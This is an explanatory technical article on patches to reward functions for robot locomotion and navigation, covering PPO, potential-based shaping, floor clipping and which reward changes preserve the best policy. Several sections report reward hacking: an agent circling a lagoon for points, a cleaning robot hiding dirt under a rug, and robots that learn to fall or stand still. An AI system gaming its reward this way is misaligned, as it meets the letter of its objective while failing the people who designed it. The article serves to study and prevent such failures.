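# Hand-tuned patches in reward functions for robot locomotion and navigation

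## How reward code for walking and navigating robots works

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent acts, the environment (for robots, usually a physics simulator) advances one time step, and the reward function returns a number. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the sum of these numbers. Engineers use this method to teach legged robots to walk and mobile robots to find their way to a target. The reward code is usually short and rarely stays unchanged. When training fails, someone adds a line, such as a limit on how negative the reward can go, a penalty for falling, or a check for values that are not numbers. Such a line is a patch, a hand-tuned addition to reward or environment code that stops a training failure without redefining the task.

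### The basic terms

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs a probability distribution over actions. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Their policy takes in body velocity, joint positions and terrain heights, and sets new target positions for the joints 50 times a second. Each episode, the run from one reset to the next, ends when the robot's body hits something or after 20 seconds (1,000 steps). The later section on termination penalties explains the difference between these two endings.

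What training maximises is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a time step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With a common setting of γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.02 seconds, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one ten seconds away for less than 1%. A penalty that comes ten seconds after the mistake that caused it therefore has almost no weight at the moment of the mistake.

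The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls the de facto standard for legged robots. It is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it slightly adjusts the policy network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. In each round, the current policy controls many simulated robots for a short stretch, and a second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state (the value estimate). PPO then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if they turned out worse. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 robots for 24 steps per round, which gives 98,304 samples, and completed 1,500 rounds in under 20 minutes.

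The "clip range" in PPO configuration files, often 0.2, limits how much one update can gain from changing an action's probability, and is unrelated to clipping rewards. PPO uses only the reward values and never differentiates the code that produces them. A sharp corner in a reward function is therefore harmless in itself, but training suffers when the function gives a good action and a bad one the same reward.

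### A reward for walking

Rudin and colleagues train a robot to follow a commanded velocity, using a reward that is a weighted sum of nine terms. An asterisk marks a commanded or target value, the z axis points along gravity, and φ(x) means exp(−‖x‖²/0.25).

| Term | Quantity | Weight (before multiplying by the time step) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | $\phi(v^*_{xy} - v_{xy})$ | 1 |
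| Angular velocity tracking | $\phi(\omega^*_z - \omega_z)$ | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | $-v_z^2$ | 4 |
| Roll and pitch rates | $-\lVert \omega_{xy} \rVert^2$ | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | $-\lVert \ddot q \rVert^2 - \lVert \dot q \rVert^2$ | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | $-\lVert \tau \rVert^2$ | 0.00002 |
| Action rate | $-\lVert \dot q^* \rVert^2$ | 0.25 |
| Collisions | $-n_{\text{collision}}$ | 0.001 |
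| Feet air time | $\sum_f (t_{\text{air},f} - 0.5)$ | 2 |

Only the two tracking terms describe the task. The squared penalties are meant to make motion smoother, and the air-time term rewards longer steps, largely because they look better.

The function φ equals 1 when the robot matches the command exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows. An error of 0.1 m/s still earns 0.96, an error of 0.5 m/s earns 0.37, and an error of 1 m/s earns 0.02. So a robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s earns almost nothing for linear tracking. If the command is 0.3 m/s, the same robot earns 70% of the available linear tracking reward and incurs almost no penalties. How much reward a robot gets for standing still therefore depends on the range of commands, which is set in a different part of the configuration from the reward.

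The tracking terms add at most 1.5 per second in total, while the squared penalties have no limit. A body bouncing vertically at 0.5 m/s loses 1.0 per second, which cancels the reward for perfect linear tracking. An untrained robot that flails its legs can therefore receive a large negative total, which is the usual reason for clipping the sum at zero, as the legged_gym family of code can do.

The nine reward terms did not guarantee good walking. Rudin and colleagues report that their policies always learned to trot but often dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low. The researchers had to tune the weights before the policies were fit for the real robot. For the two-legged robot Cassie, they also needed a reward term for standing on one foot.

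For two ANYmal models, Sabatini and colleagues still use the 2021 form, a weighted sum of nine terms with the same exponential function, the same width and the same tracking weights of 1.0 and 0.5. Other weights differ. The vertical-velocity weight is 2 instead of 4, and the weight on unwanted contacts is 1.0 instead of 0.001. A thousandfold change in one weight for the same task suggests how much of the reward is hand-tuned. For the humanoid robots H1 and G1, they add several more terms, including a penalty of 200 for falling, and they note that high reward on some tasks, particularly G1 walking, did not always mean natural movement.

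### A reward for navigation

Navigation rewards tend to follow a simpler template. With $d_t$ as the distance to the goal at step t,

$$r_t = w_p\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + w_g\,[\text{arrived}] - w_c\,[\text{collided}] - c$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the event happened at this step and 0 otherwise. The robot earns reward for progress, receives a bonus on arrival, pays for collisions, and pays a small cost c at every step so that it does not dawdle.

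The ratios between the weights largely determine which behaviour the reward favours. With a collision penalty of 5 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, and leaving discounting aside, one collision reduces the total reward as much as 500 extra steps, so scraping a wall increases the total only if it saves more than 500 steps. Lowering the collision penalty to 0.5 reduces that threshold to 50 steps, which is one second at 50 steps a second. The reward also depends on how distance is measured. If $d_t$ is the straight-line distance to the goal, a robot that has to walk around a long wall loses reward for the first half of the detour. It gains reward throughout the same walk if $d_t$ is measured along the shortest open path.

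### The order of operations

Most patches are single lines, and their effect depends on where they appear in the code. The sequence below is condensed from *legged_robot.py*, the base class of LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots.

```
failed, timed_out = check_termination(state)

total = 0
for name in terms:
    r = terms[name](state) * weight[name] * dt
    total += r
    episode_sums[name] += r              # what the logs show

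if only_positive_rewards:
    total = max(total, 0)                # floor clip

total += weight["termination"] * dt * failed
```

After this the number goes to the learning algorithm, which may normalise it again.

Noise enters before these lines run, either in the sensor readings or as random pushes on the simulated body. The termination check can also contain a patch. LeggedGym-Ex resets a robot only after a failure has lasted for a set time, so a brief knock does not end the episode. Limits on single terms and guards against invalid values go inside the loop. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, for instance, recommends replacing NaN (the floating-point code for "not a number") with zero inside the term that produced it. Any floor or cap on the total reward comes after the sum, and the termination penalty comes last.

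The penalty is deliberately added last, after the floor clip, so that it reaches the learner at full size. Inside the sum, it can vanish when the clip raises a negative total to zero. Sabatini and colleagues put their falling penalty inside the sum, which works because their formula has no clip after it. Anyone who copies their weights into code that clips the sum will lose most or all of the penalty without seeing an error.

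Some patches are outside the reward function, so a reviewer who reads only that function can miss them. PyTorch's *RewardClipping* is a wrapper that clips rewards after the environment produces them, and the training library usually handles normalisation. Time-outs need handling in both the reward function and the training code. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* leaves them out of its termination term, and Rudin and colleagues correct for them in the critic's training target.

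The logs can also be misleading. The LeggedGym-Ex code updates the per-term sums inside the loop, before the clip, so they record the unclipped reward. If the clip is active on most steps, the logged curves show a quantity that the policy is not being trained on.

Nearly all reward code multiplies its terms by the time step dt. *task layer*, a set of notes on the mjlab framework, describes this as a way to make rewards independent of the frame rate. This works for terms that measure a rate. A velocity term held for one second adds up to the same total at 50 or 100 steps a second. But rewards for one-off events then depend on the frame rate. An arrival bonus configured as 10 adds 0.2 at 50 steps a second and 0.1 at 100. The progress term of a navigation reward shrinks in the same way because it is already a difference between two steps. The discount factor γ also applies per step, so halving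 dt without adjusting γ halves the number of seconds over which future rewards influence training.

### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

Reward code can run without errors and still train the wrong behaviour. A reward function is misspecified when its highest-scoring behaviour differs from the intended objective, which is what the designer wants the robot to do. Reward hacking is gaining high reward through behaviour that serves the intended objective badly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as the name for this problem and defines it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The paper attributes the problem to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

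The standard example of a faulty reward function comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish a race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, point out that with a slightly different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever. The problem therefore came from the map as well as the scoring, and a review of the scoring code would not have shown the map's part in it.

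Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

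Two measures are a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can improve one measure while worsening the other. Let J₁ be the game score and J₂ be success in the race. If policy π finishes the course and policy π′ circles the lagoon, switching from π to π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂, so the pair is hackable.

This is a demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only when one of them is constant and so gives no reason to prefer any policy. By that test every reward in this field is hackable, including the nine-term table. The definition becomes useful once the set is small, because for any finite set of policies some non-trivial pairs of reward functions are unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition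 particularly strict, and applies it to just two policies, a newly optimised one and a reference. Someone reviewing a patch similarly has two policies to compare, one trained before the change and one after.

The definition is also broader than misspecification. Even when the policy that earns the most reward is exactly right, a bad policy can still earn more than a mediocre one, and training often stops well short of the best policy.

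### Two reasons for a patch

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observe in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use a substitute reward because it is easier to measure or optimise than the true one. Patches are similarly of two kinds. Some help when the reward is right but its signal is too rare, too noisy or too large for the algorithm to make progress. Others are added when training reveals that the reward is wrong, and they block the particular behaviour that someone noticed. Even the first kind has a drawback, because added rewards can make an intractable task learnable but replace the true objective with a proxy, as Dharna and colleagues point out.

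The same line of code can serve either purpose. Suppose an engineer limits the torque penalty in the nine-term reward to 0.3 per second. If the simulator occasionally produces an absurd torque, say 1,000 newton-metres on one joint for one step, the uncapped penalty for that step is 0.4, which cancels the reward from 13 steps of perfect tracking. The cap removes this artefact and leaves ordinary walking alone. But suppose the engineer added the cap because the robot would not trot fast. Twelve joints at 40 newton-metres each incur a penalty of about 0.4 per second, which is already over the limit, so extra torque adds no further penalty. The cap then changes what the robot is trained to do without fixing the real fault, a torque weight too high for the task.

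Comments in reward code do not always describe what the code does. In the LeggedGym-Ex guide's example on avoiding reward hacking, a comment on a reward for forward velocity warns that the robot can just stand still. The corrected version multiplies the velocity by a variable named `is_moving`, with a comment saying that this requires "active stepping". However, the variable tests whether the *commanded* speed is above 0.1. A robot that stands still gets zero reward under both versions, and a robot that slides forward on its belly when commanded to walk gets the same reward under both. The change does remove the reward for moving forward when the command is to stay put, which may be useful, but it does not enforce stepping as the comment claims.

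## Which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged

A reward function ranks policies by expected return, so a reviewer can judge a patch by whether it changes that ranking, without relying on the comment beside it. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π under the raw reward, and J′(π) is its expected return under the patched reward. The strict test is whether J and J′ put every pair of policies in the same order. A weaker test is whether the same policies maximise J and J′.

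Preserving only the best behaviour would be enough if training always found it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that learning algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire ranking of behaviours.

Both forms use the raw reward as the standard. If the raw reward is misspecified, a patch that passes does not correct the error.

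### Multiplying by a constant

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c does not change which behaviour is best. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so every return is multiplied by c, and the average return J(π) of a policy π becomes cJ(π). Since c is positive, cJ(π₁) > cJ(π₂) exactly when J(π₁) > J(π₂), so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any episode length, discount factor and amount of randomness.

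Scaling every reward includes scaling the terms the code adds late, such as a termination penalty added after the sum is clipped at a floor. Halving the sum but not that penalty doubles the penalty for falling relative to the other rewards.

Scaling the reward can still change how training goes. Many PPO set-ups add a bonus with a fixed weight for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of actions, so multiplying the rewards by ten makes the bonus count for a tenth as much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that scaling can also change which policy maximises reward plus entropy.

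### Adding a constant

Adding a constant b to every reward raises the return of an episode of T steps by

$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding a constant b to the reward at every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if every episode has the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. The same holds if episodes never end, in which case the amount is b/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. But robot episodes usually end early, when the robot falls or reaches its goal. The episode length T then depends on the policy, and a positive b rewards the robot for making the episode last longer.

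Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 in 10 steps, has a limit of 100 steps, and gets a bonus of 0.1 per step. Without discounting, going straight to the goal earns 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, while wandering until time runs out earns 100 × 0.1 = 10. The best plan is to wander for 99 steps and reach the goal on the hundredth, which earns 11. With discounting at γ = 0.99, wandering still earns more than the direct route, about 6.3 compared with 1.9. A robot next to the goal gains by waiting one more step whenever the bonus exceeds (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 here.

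*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid task with a reward of −1 for each step until the goal. Changing the −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal.

A negative constant has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to end the episode in any way it can, including a bad one. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both effects in small grid worlds, for agents that learn from demonstrations. With all-positive rewards, the agents failed to learn and their episodes always ran to the time limit. With all-negative rewards, they did well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they finished sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often.

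*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes treating a finished episode, in tasks of varying length, as one that continues forever in a dead state with zero reward. Viewed this way, the bonus is not a constant shift, because the dead state does not receive it. To make the shift harmless, the code would have to give b/(1−γ) on the last step instead of b. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 that is 10, ten times the value of the goal, which gives some idea of how badly a bonus of 0.1 distorts this task. Survival bonuses on real walking tasks come up later, with termination penalties.

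Even when adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, it affects exploration. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats the shift as a change in the learner's starting estimates. If a value network starts near zero, a small positive shift makes actions already tried look better than untried ones, so the agent keeps choosing them. A negative shift encourages it to try others.

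### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found in 1999 a much larger family of safe additions. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that the optimal policies stay the same whatever Φ is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse: apart from rescaling, no other addition that depends only on the transition can guarantee this without knowledge of the environment or its rewards.

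The proof is short. Over an episode that visits states s₀ to s_T, the added rewards contribute

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Over two steps, the sum is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every intermediate state in a longer episode. This leaves the starting potential, which no action can influence, and a term for the final state. If the final term is zero, every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so shaping meets the strict test as well as the weak one.

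For navigation, the natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, Φ = −d. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres away and moves one metre per step, with γ = 0.99. The shaping reward is 10 − 0.99 × 9 = 1.09 for a step forward, 10 − 0.99 × 11 = −0.89 for a step back, and 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1 for standing still. The discounted total is 10 whether the robot walks straight to the goal, takes a detour that ends there, or stands still forever, since 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Shaping therefore adds no extra incentive to reach the goal, but the robot receives the reward sooner if it walks straight there.

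The progress term in the usual navigation reward, $d_{t-1} - d_t$, has no γ, so it equals exact shaping minus a penalty of (1−γ) times the remaining distance at each step. This adds a mild preference for getting close quickly. How the reward handles the end of an episode matters more. Suppose the goal is ten metres away, the progress weight is 1, and a collision carries a penalty of 5 and ends the episode. A robot that crashes after nine metres of progress finishes at about +4, ahead of a robot that never moved. Under exact shaping with a potential of zero after the crash, it would finish at about 5 and the stationary robot at 10, the same order as under the collision penalty alone.

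### The potential where an episode ends

The term γᵀΦ(s_T), the discounted potential of the final state, can change which behaviour is best because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two terminal states, each one step away. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, even though its original reward is lower. Setting the potential to zero at every terminal state prevents this.

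Grześ requires zero potential wherever a trajectory stops, including at step limits. This is correct if the learner treats a time-out as a true ending. If the code bootstraps there, by adding the critic's estimate of the return still to come, the potential should keep its normal value. A critic that has learned the shaped values estimates V(s) − Φ(s), and its −Φ(s_T) cancels the leftover term. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this setup in its experiments, with zero potential at goals and hazards and the normal potential at time-outs. A reviewer should also check that the code resets any stored potential or distance when the episode resets. Otherwise, the first step of the new episode rewards or penalises the robot for being moved back to the start.

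If potentials are negative elsewhere, setting them to zero at terminal states gives a positive shaping reward, −Φ(s), for any step into a terminal state, even a pool of lava. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world, where the potential is based on straight-line distance, a robot halfway to the goal gets about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Total shaping over an episode is the same whether the robot ends in lava or reaches the goal, so lava is never optimal, but a learner that still acts almost at random has not yet learned this. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

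### What shaping does to learning

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why shaping can greatly affect training even though it leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. For learners that keep a table of action values, adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as initialising the table with the potential. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and it can speed up or slow down learning depending on how good that guess is.

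Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this with PPO, in 160 runs where the agent saw only a small patch of the map. In one task, agents had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. Averaged over training, they succeeded 84% of the time when the potential followed the shortest open path, 56% with no shaping and 45% when it used the straight-line distance. The difference between 56% and 45% is within the noise, but the straight-line potential clearly did not help, because it points through the lava. Both potentials pass the invariance test. On an easier task with a narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 unshaped runs learned it. The researchers suspected the small reward for standing still, but reversing its sign did not stop the loops, and the cause remains unknown.

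*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential can also change during training, so an engineer can refine it without changing which behaviour is best.

Shaping cannot fix a flawed reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, rewarded a simulated cleaning robot using a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, and added distance-based shaping to speed up learning. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Shaping helped it learn to optimise the sensor reading, which was the wrong objective. The trained policy hid dirt twice, delivered none to the bin, and scored 23 out of a possible 24.

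### The short list of safe changes

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution is any change that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same, such as giving more reward when a step happens to end well and correspondingly less when it ends badly. Adding zero-mean noise to the reward leaves the ranking unchanged for the same reason. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, so the result is only a guide for robots with continuous joints.

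Any other change to the reward reorders some pair of policies. This includes nearly every non-linear function of the per-step reward, even those that never swap the order of two individual rewards. Suppose one robot earns 1 on each of three steps by cutting a corner, then gets −10 for hitting a wall. Its total is −7, while a robot that stands still gets 0. If each reward is clipped to lie between −1 and 1, the first robot's total becomes 3 − 1 = 2, and it ranks above the one that stands still. Clipping didn't swap the order of any two rewards, but it changed the order of the totals by shrinking the penalty for hitting the wall from 10 to 1.

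Applying the function to the whole episode's return avoids that problem, but it can still change which policy is best when returns are random. For example, a certain return of 4 is worse than an even chance of 0 or 10, which averages 5. After taking square roots, the certain return becomes 2 and the gamble averages about 1.6, so the certain return ranks higher. Simulated robots face random terrain and pushes, so nearly every policy has a random return.

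Clipping does not always change the best behaviour. If the raw reward takes only the values 0 and 10, clipping it at 1 is the same as dividing it by ten. A lone arrival bonus can therefore be clipped without changing the best behaviour, but clipping can change it once someone adds a second term.

The weaker test admits more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that a new reward R₂ keeps the optimal policies of the old one exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

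$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ is the value function under the new reward. In other words, the patch may do what it likes to inferior actions as long as they stay inferior.

One case comes up constantly in reward code. Suppose a patch only ever lowers rewards, and an optimal policy π* never triggers it. Then for every other policy π,

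$$J'(\pi^*) = J(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi) \ge J'(\pi),$$

so π* is still optimal. This covers a cap set above anything the best policy earns in a step, and a penalty for falling if the best policy never falls. On rough ground even the best policy falls sometimes, and then the first equality no longer holds. There is no such argument for patches that raise rewards. A floor clip can lift a bad policy above the best one even if the best one never touches the floor.

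### Why a patch that fails may still be useful

The invariance test is about the policy an ideal learner would end up with. A policy that falls over within half a second is far from that, so it doesn't yet matter whether the reward ranks two excellent gaits correctly. The reward does need to score falling late above falling early. A patch that misranks the best policies but ranks the worst ones correctly may therefore be useful early in training.

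*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues for shaping that may change the optimal policy. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, an agent that has not yet found the goal gets the same return whether it gets close or stays away, so it has no lasting incentive to approach. The paper deliberately drops this terminal condition to provide that incentive, and its complete procedure recovers the true optimum. Hand-tuned reward code tends to lack such a recovery step. A patch that can change the optimal policy is easiest to defend when it stops acting once the robot is competent, or when someone has planned to remove it.

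Some failures can still come from the patch itself. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded their agents for progress without penalizing retreat, none of 20 runs learned either task.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Sometimes the code is too tangled for algebra, and a number for how far apart two reward functions are would help. Subtracting one from the other and averaging is no good, since doubling a reward gives a large difference and no change in behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that first removes the harmless differences. It replaces each reward R with

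$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. Any potential-based shaping in R cancels in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions and returns √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

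Gleave and colleagues tested the distance on a maze where policies trained on the true reward scored −5.19. A learned reward at distance 0.036 from the true one produced policies that scored −5.47, and two at distances 0.57 and 0.78 produced policies that scored −27.3 and −30.7. To defeat the method, they also designed a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a single "mirage" state behind a wall, where it gave a higher reward than the goal. Measured on random movements, its distance was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward, yet policies trained on it scored −30.4. Only a sample that mixed random and expert behaviour revealed the difference, raising the distance to 0.397. Exploits in patched reward code often involve rarely visited states like this one, so a small distance is weak evidence that two rewards produce similar behaviour unless the sample includes the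 states a trained agent would visit.

EPIC has two further problems when applied to robots. The first is that it pairs states at random, so a pair may show a robot upright at one step and upside down at the next, and an acceleration penalty computed on such a pair is meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces a distance called DARD, which reduces this problem by using the environment's own transitions. The second is that EPIC ignores constants added to the reward, by design, because Gleave and colleagues assume episodes that never end. It would therefore give a distance of zero between the goal reward above and the same reward with 0.1 added per step, unless the sample includes the zero-reward dead state that follows termination.

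Skalse, Motwani and colleagues define a family of distances, STARC, with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it gives upper and lower bounds on how much return one can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one version had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The estimates were much rougher in a continuous simulation of a two-jointed arm. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been 0, and the distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates correctly placed the shaped copy closer than the negative, but a value of 0.90 could not be used to certify a patch. For a one-line change, working through the algebra is quicker and more reliable.

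### Verdicts on common patches

The verdicts below compare each patch with the raw reward. "Optimum only" marks changes that keep the best policy and may reorder the rest.

| Change | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by one positive constant | Safe | Check the entropy weight and learning rate |
| Add zero-mean noise to the reward | Safe | The mean must be zero for every state and action |
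| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Safe under conditions | Same γ as in training; Φ = 0 at terminal states |
| Add a constant per step | Safe under conditions | All episodes equally long, or none ever ends |
| Divide by a running estimate of reward size | Safe under conditions | The estimate has settled and applies to every reward |
| Add a penalty for falling or colliding | Safe under conditions (optimum only) | The best policy never triggers it |
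| Cap the total reward | Safe under conditions (optimum only) | The best policy never reaches the cap |
| Replace invalid rewards with zero | Safe under conditions | Invalid values strike at random, whatever the robot does |
| Pay for progress without γ | Changes the objective | Small effect on the way, larger where episodes end early |
| Pay for progress and ignore retreat | Changes the objective | Going back and forth earns reward |
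| Clip the total reward at zero | Changes the objective | Harmless only if no policy goes below zero |
| Squash each reward with a curve such as tanh | Changes the objective | Harmless if the only values are zero and one other |
| Change the weight of one term | Changes the objective | This is a new trade-off between terms |

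## Clipping rewards at zero

A floor clip replaces any negative total reward with zero. The option `only_positive_rewards` turns it on in legged_gym, the code that Rudin and colleagues released with their ANYmal work. According to a comment beside the option, the clip is meant to avoid early-termination problems. The termination term comes after the clip, according to another comment in the reward code.

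Later frameworks keep the clip but change the code and settings around it. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* turns the option on by default and sets the termination weight to zero, so a new robot starts with the clip and no explicit penalty for falling. NVIDIA's AnymalTerrain task, which the robot-learning library Rofunc reproduces, has no such option. It always clips the sum, then adds the termination reward for falls but not for time-outs. It keeps no running total of the termination reward, so the per-term logs omit it. Searching a codebase for the option's name would miss this version, so it helps to also search for `clip` or `clamp` with a minimum of zero.

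*MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which describes a set of training environments for the MuJoCo simulator, uses the same clip but lists the termination penalty among the terms of the clipped sum, so the clip can cancel most of the penalty. If the other terms add up to 0.03 on the step where the robot falls, penalties of 1 and 100 both leave that step's reward at 0. In the velocity-following tasks, the episode ends when the robot is upside down. The other terms probably add up to little at that point, in which case raising the termination weight would have no effect.

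### Why an untrained robot gains by falling

Suppose an untrained robot's net reward is −1.0 per second, or −0.02 per step at 50 steps per second. With γ = 0.99, staying up for a full 20-second episode gives a return of −2.0. Falling after half a second gives −0.44, because the episode ends and no more negative rewards accumulate, so PPO trains the robot to fall.

NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a page of advice from a team that trains locomotion and manipulation policies, describes the symptom as episode length crashing to zero. As an immediate remedy, it suggests a larger termination penalty, but it warns that the right size differs between tasks and is hard to find as the value estimates shift during training. Clipping rewards at zero avoids having to tune a penalty size, which probably explains much of its popularity.

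With the clip in place, no step has a reward below zero and a finished episode earns nothing more, so ending an episode early can't raise the return. It may not lower the return either. If every step's reward is below zero before clipping, a robot that topples and one that stays up both get a return of 0, so PPO has no difference in return to learn from until some of the thousands of simulated robots happen to get a positive total.

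Standing still is often the easiest way to get a positive reward. By default, LeggedGym-Ex draws forward and sideways speeds between −1 and 1 m/s and replaces 40% of commands with zero. If the remaining commands are spread evenly over that range, a motionless robot earns about 52% of the available linear tracking reward.

Clipping also reduces how much reward the robot loses by trying to walk from a standstill. Suppose standing earns 0.5 per second, and an awkward attempt at a step earns the same but incurs penalties of 5 per second. The attempt then nets 5 per second less than standing under the raw reward, but only 0.5 less under the clipped reward.

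### What the clip does to the objective

For a raw reward r, the clipped reward is

$$\max(r,0) = r + \max(-r,0).$$

The expected return under the clip is therefore

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \max(-r_t,0)\Big],$$

where the second part is the total amount by which rewards fell below zero. The agent can raise J′ by walking better, or by arranging its penalties so that the clip cancels more of them.

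Suppose two gaits each earn 0.8 per step over four steps, without discounting. Gait A incurs a penalty of 1.0 on every step, and gait B incurs a single penalty of 4.0 on the last step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A, raw | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Gait A, clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gait B, raw | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Gait B, clipped | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |

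The two gaits have the same total raw reward, but B, which does the same total damage in one burst, has a much higher clipped total. A more cautious gait, C, earns only 0.5 per step and incurs no penalties, so its total is 2.0 with or without the clip. C scores well above B on the raw reward but below B on the clipped reward, so training with the clip would replace a clean gait with a violent one.

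When the total reward is clipped at zero, penalties can at most cancel the positive reward from the same step. In the nine-term reward from the first section, perfect tracking gives 1.5 per second and the penalty on squared vertical velocity has a weight of 4. With perfect tracking and no other penalties, the total reaches zero at a vertical speed of √(1.5/4), about 0.61 m/s, so bouncing at 2 m/s gives the same reward as bouncing at 0.61 m/s. A robot that bounces on one step in five and tracks perfectly on the rest keeps at least 80% of the maximum reward, however hard it bounces.

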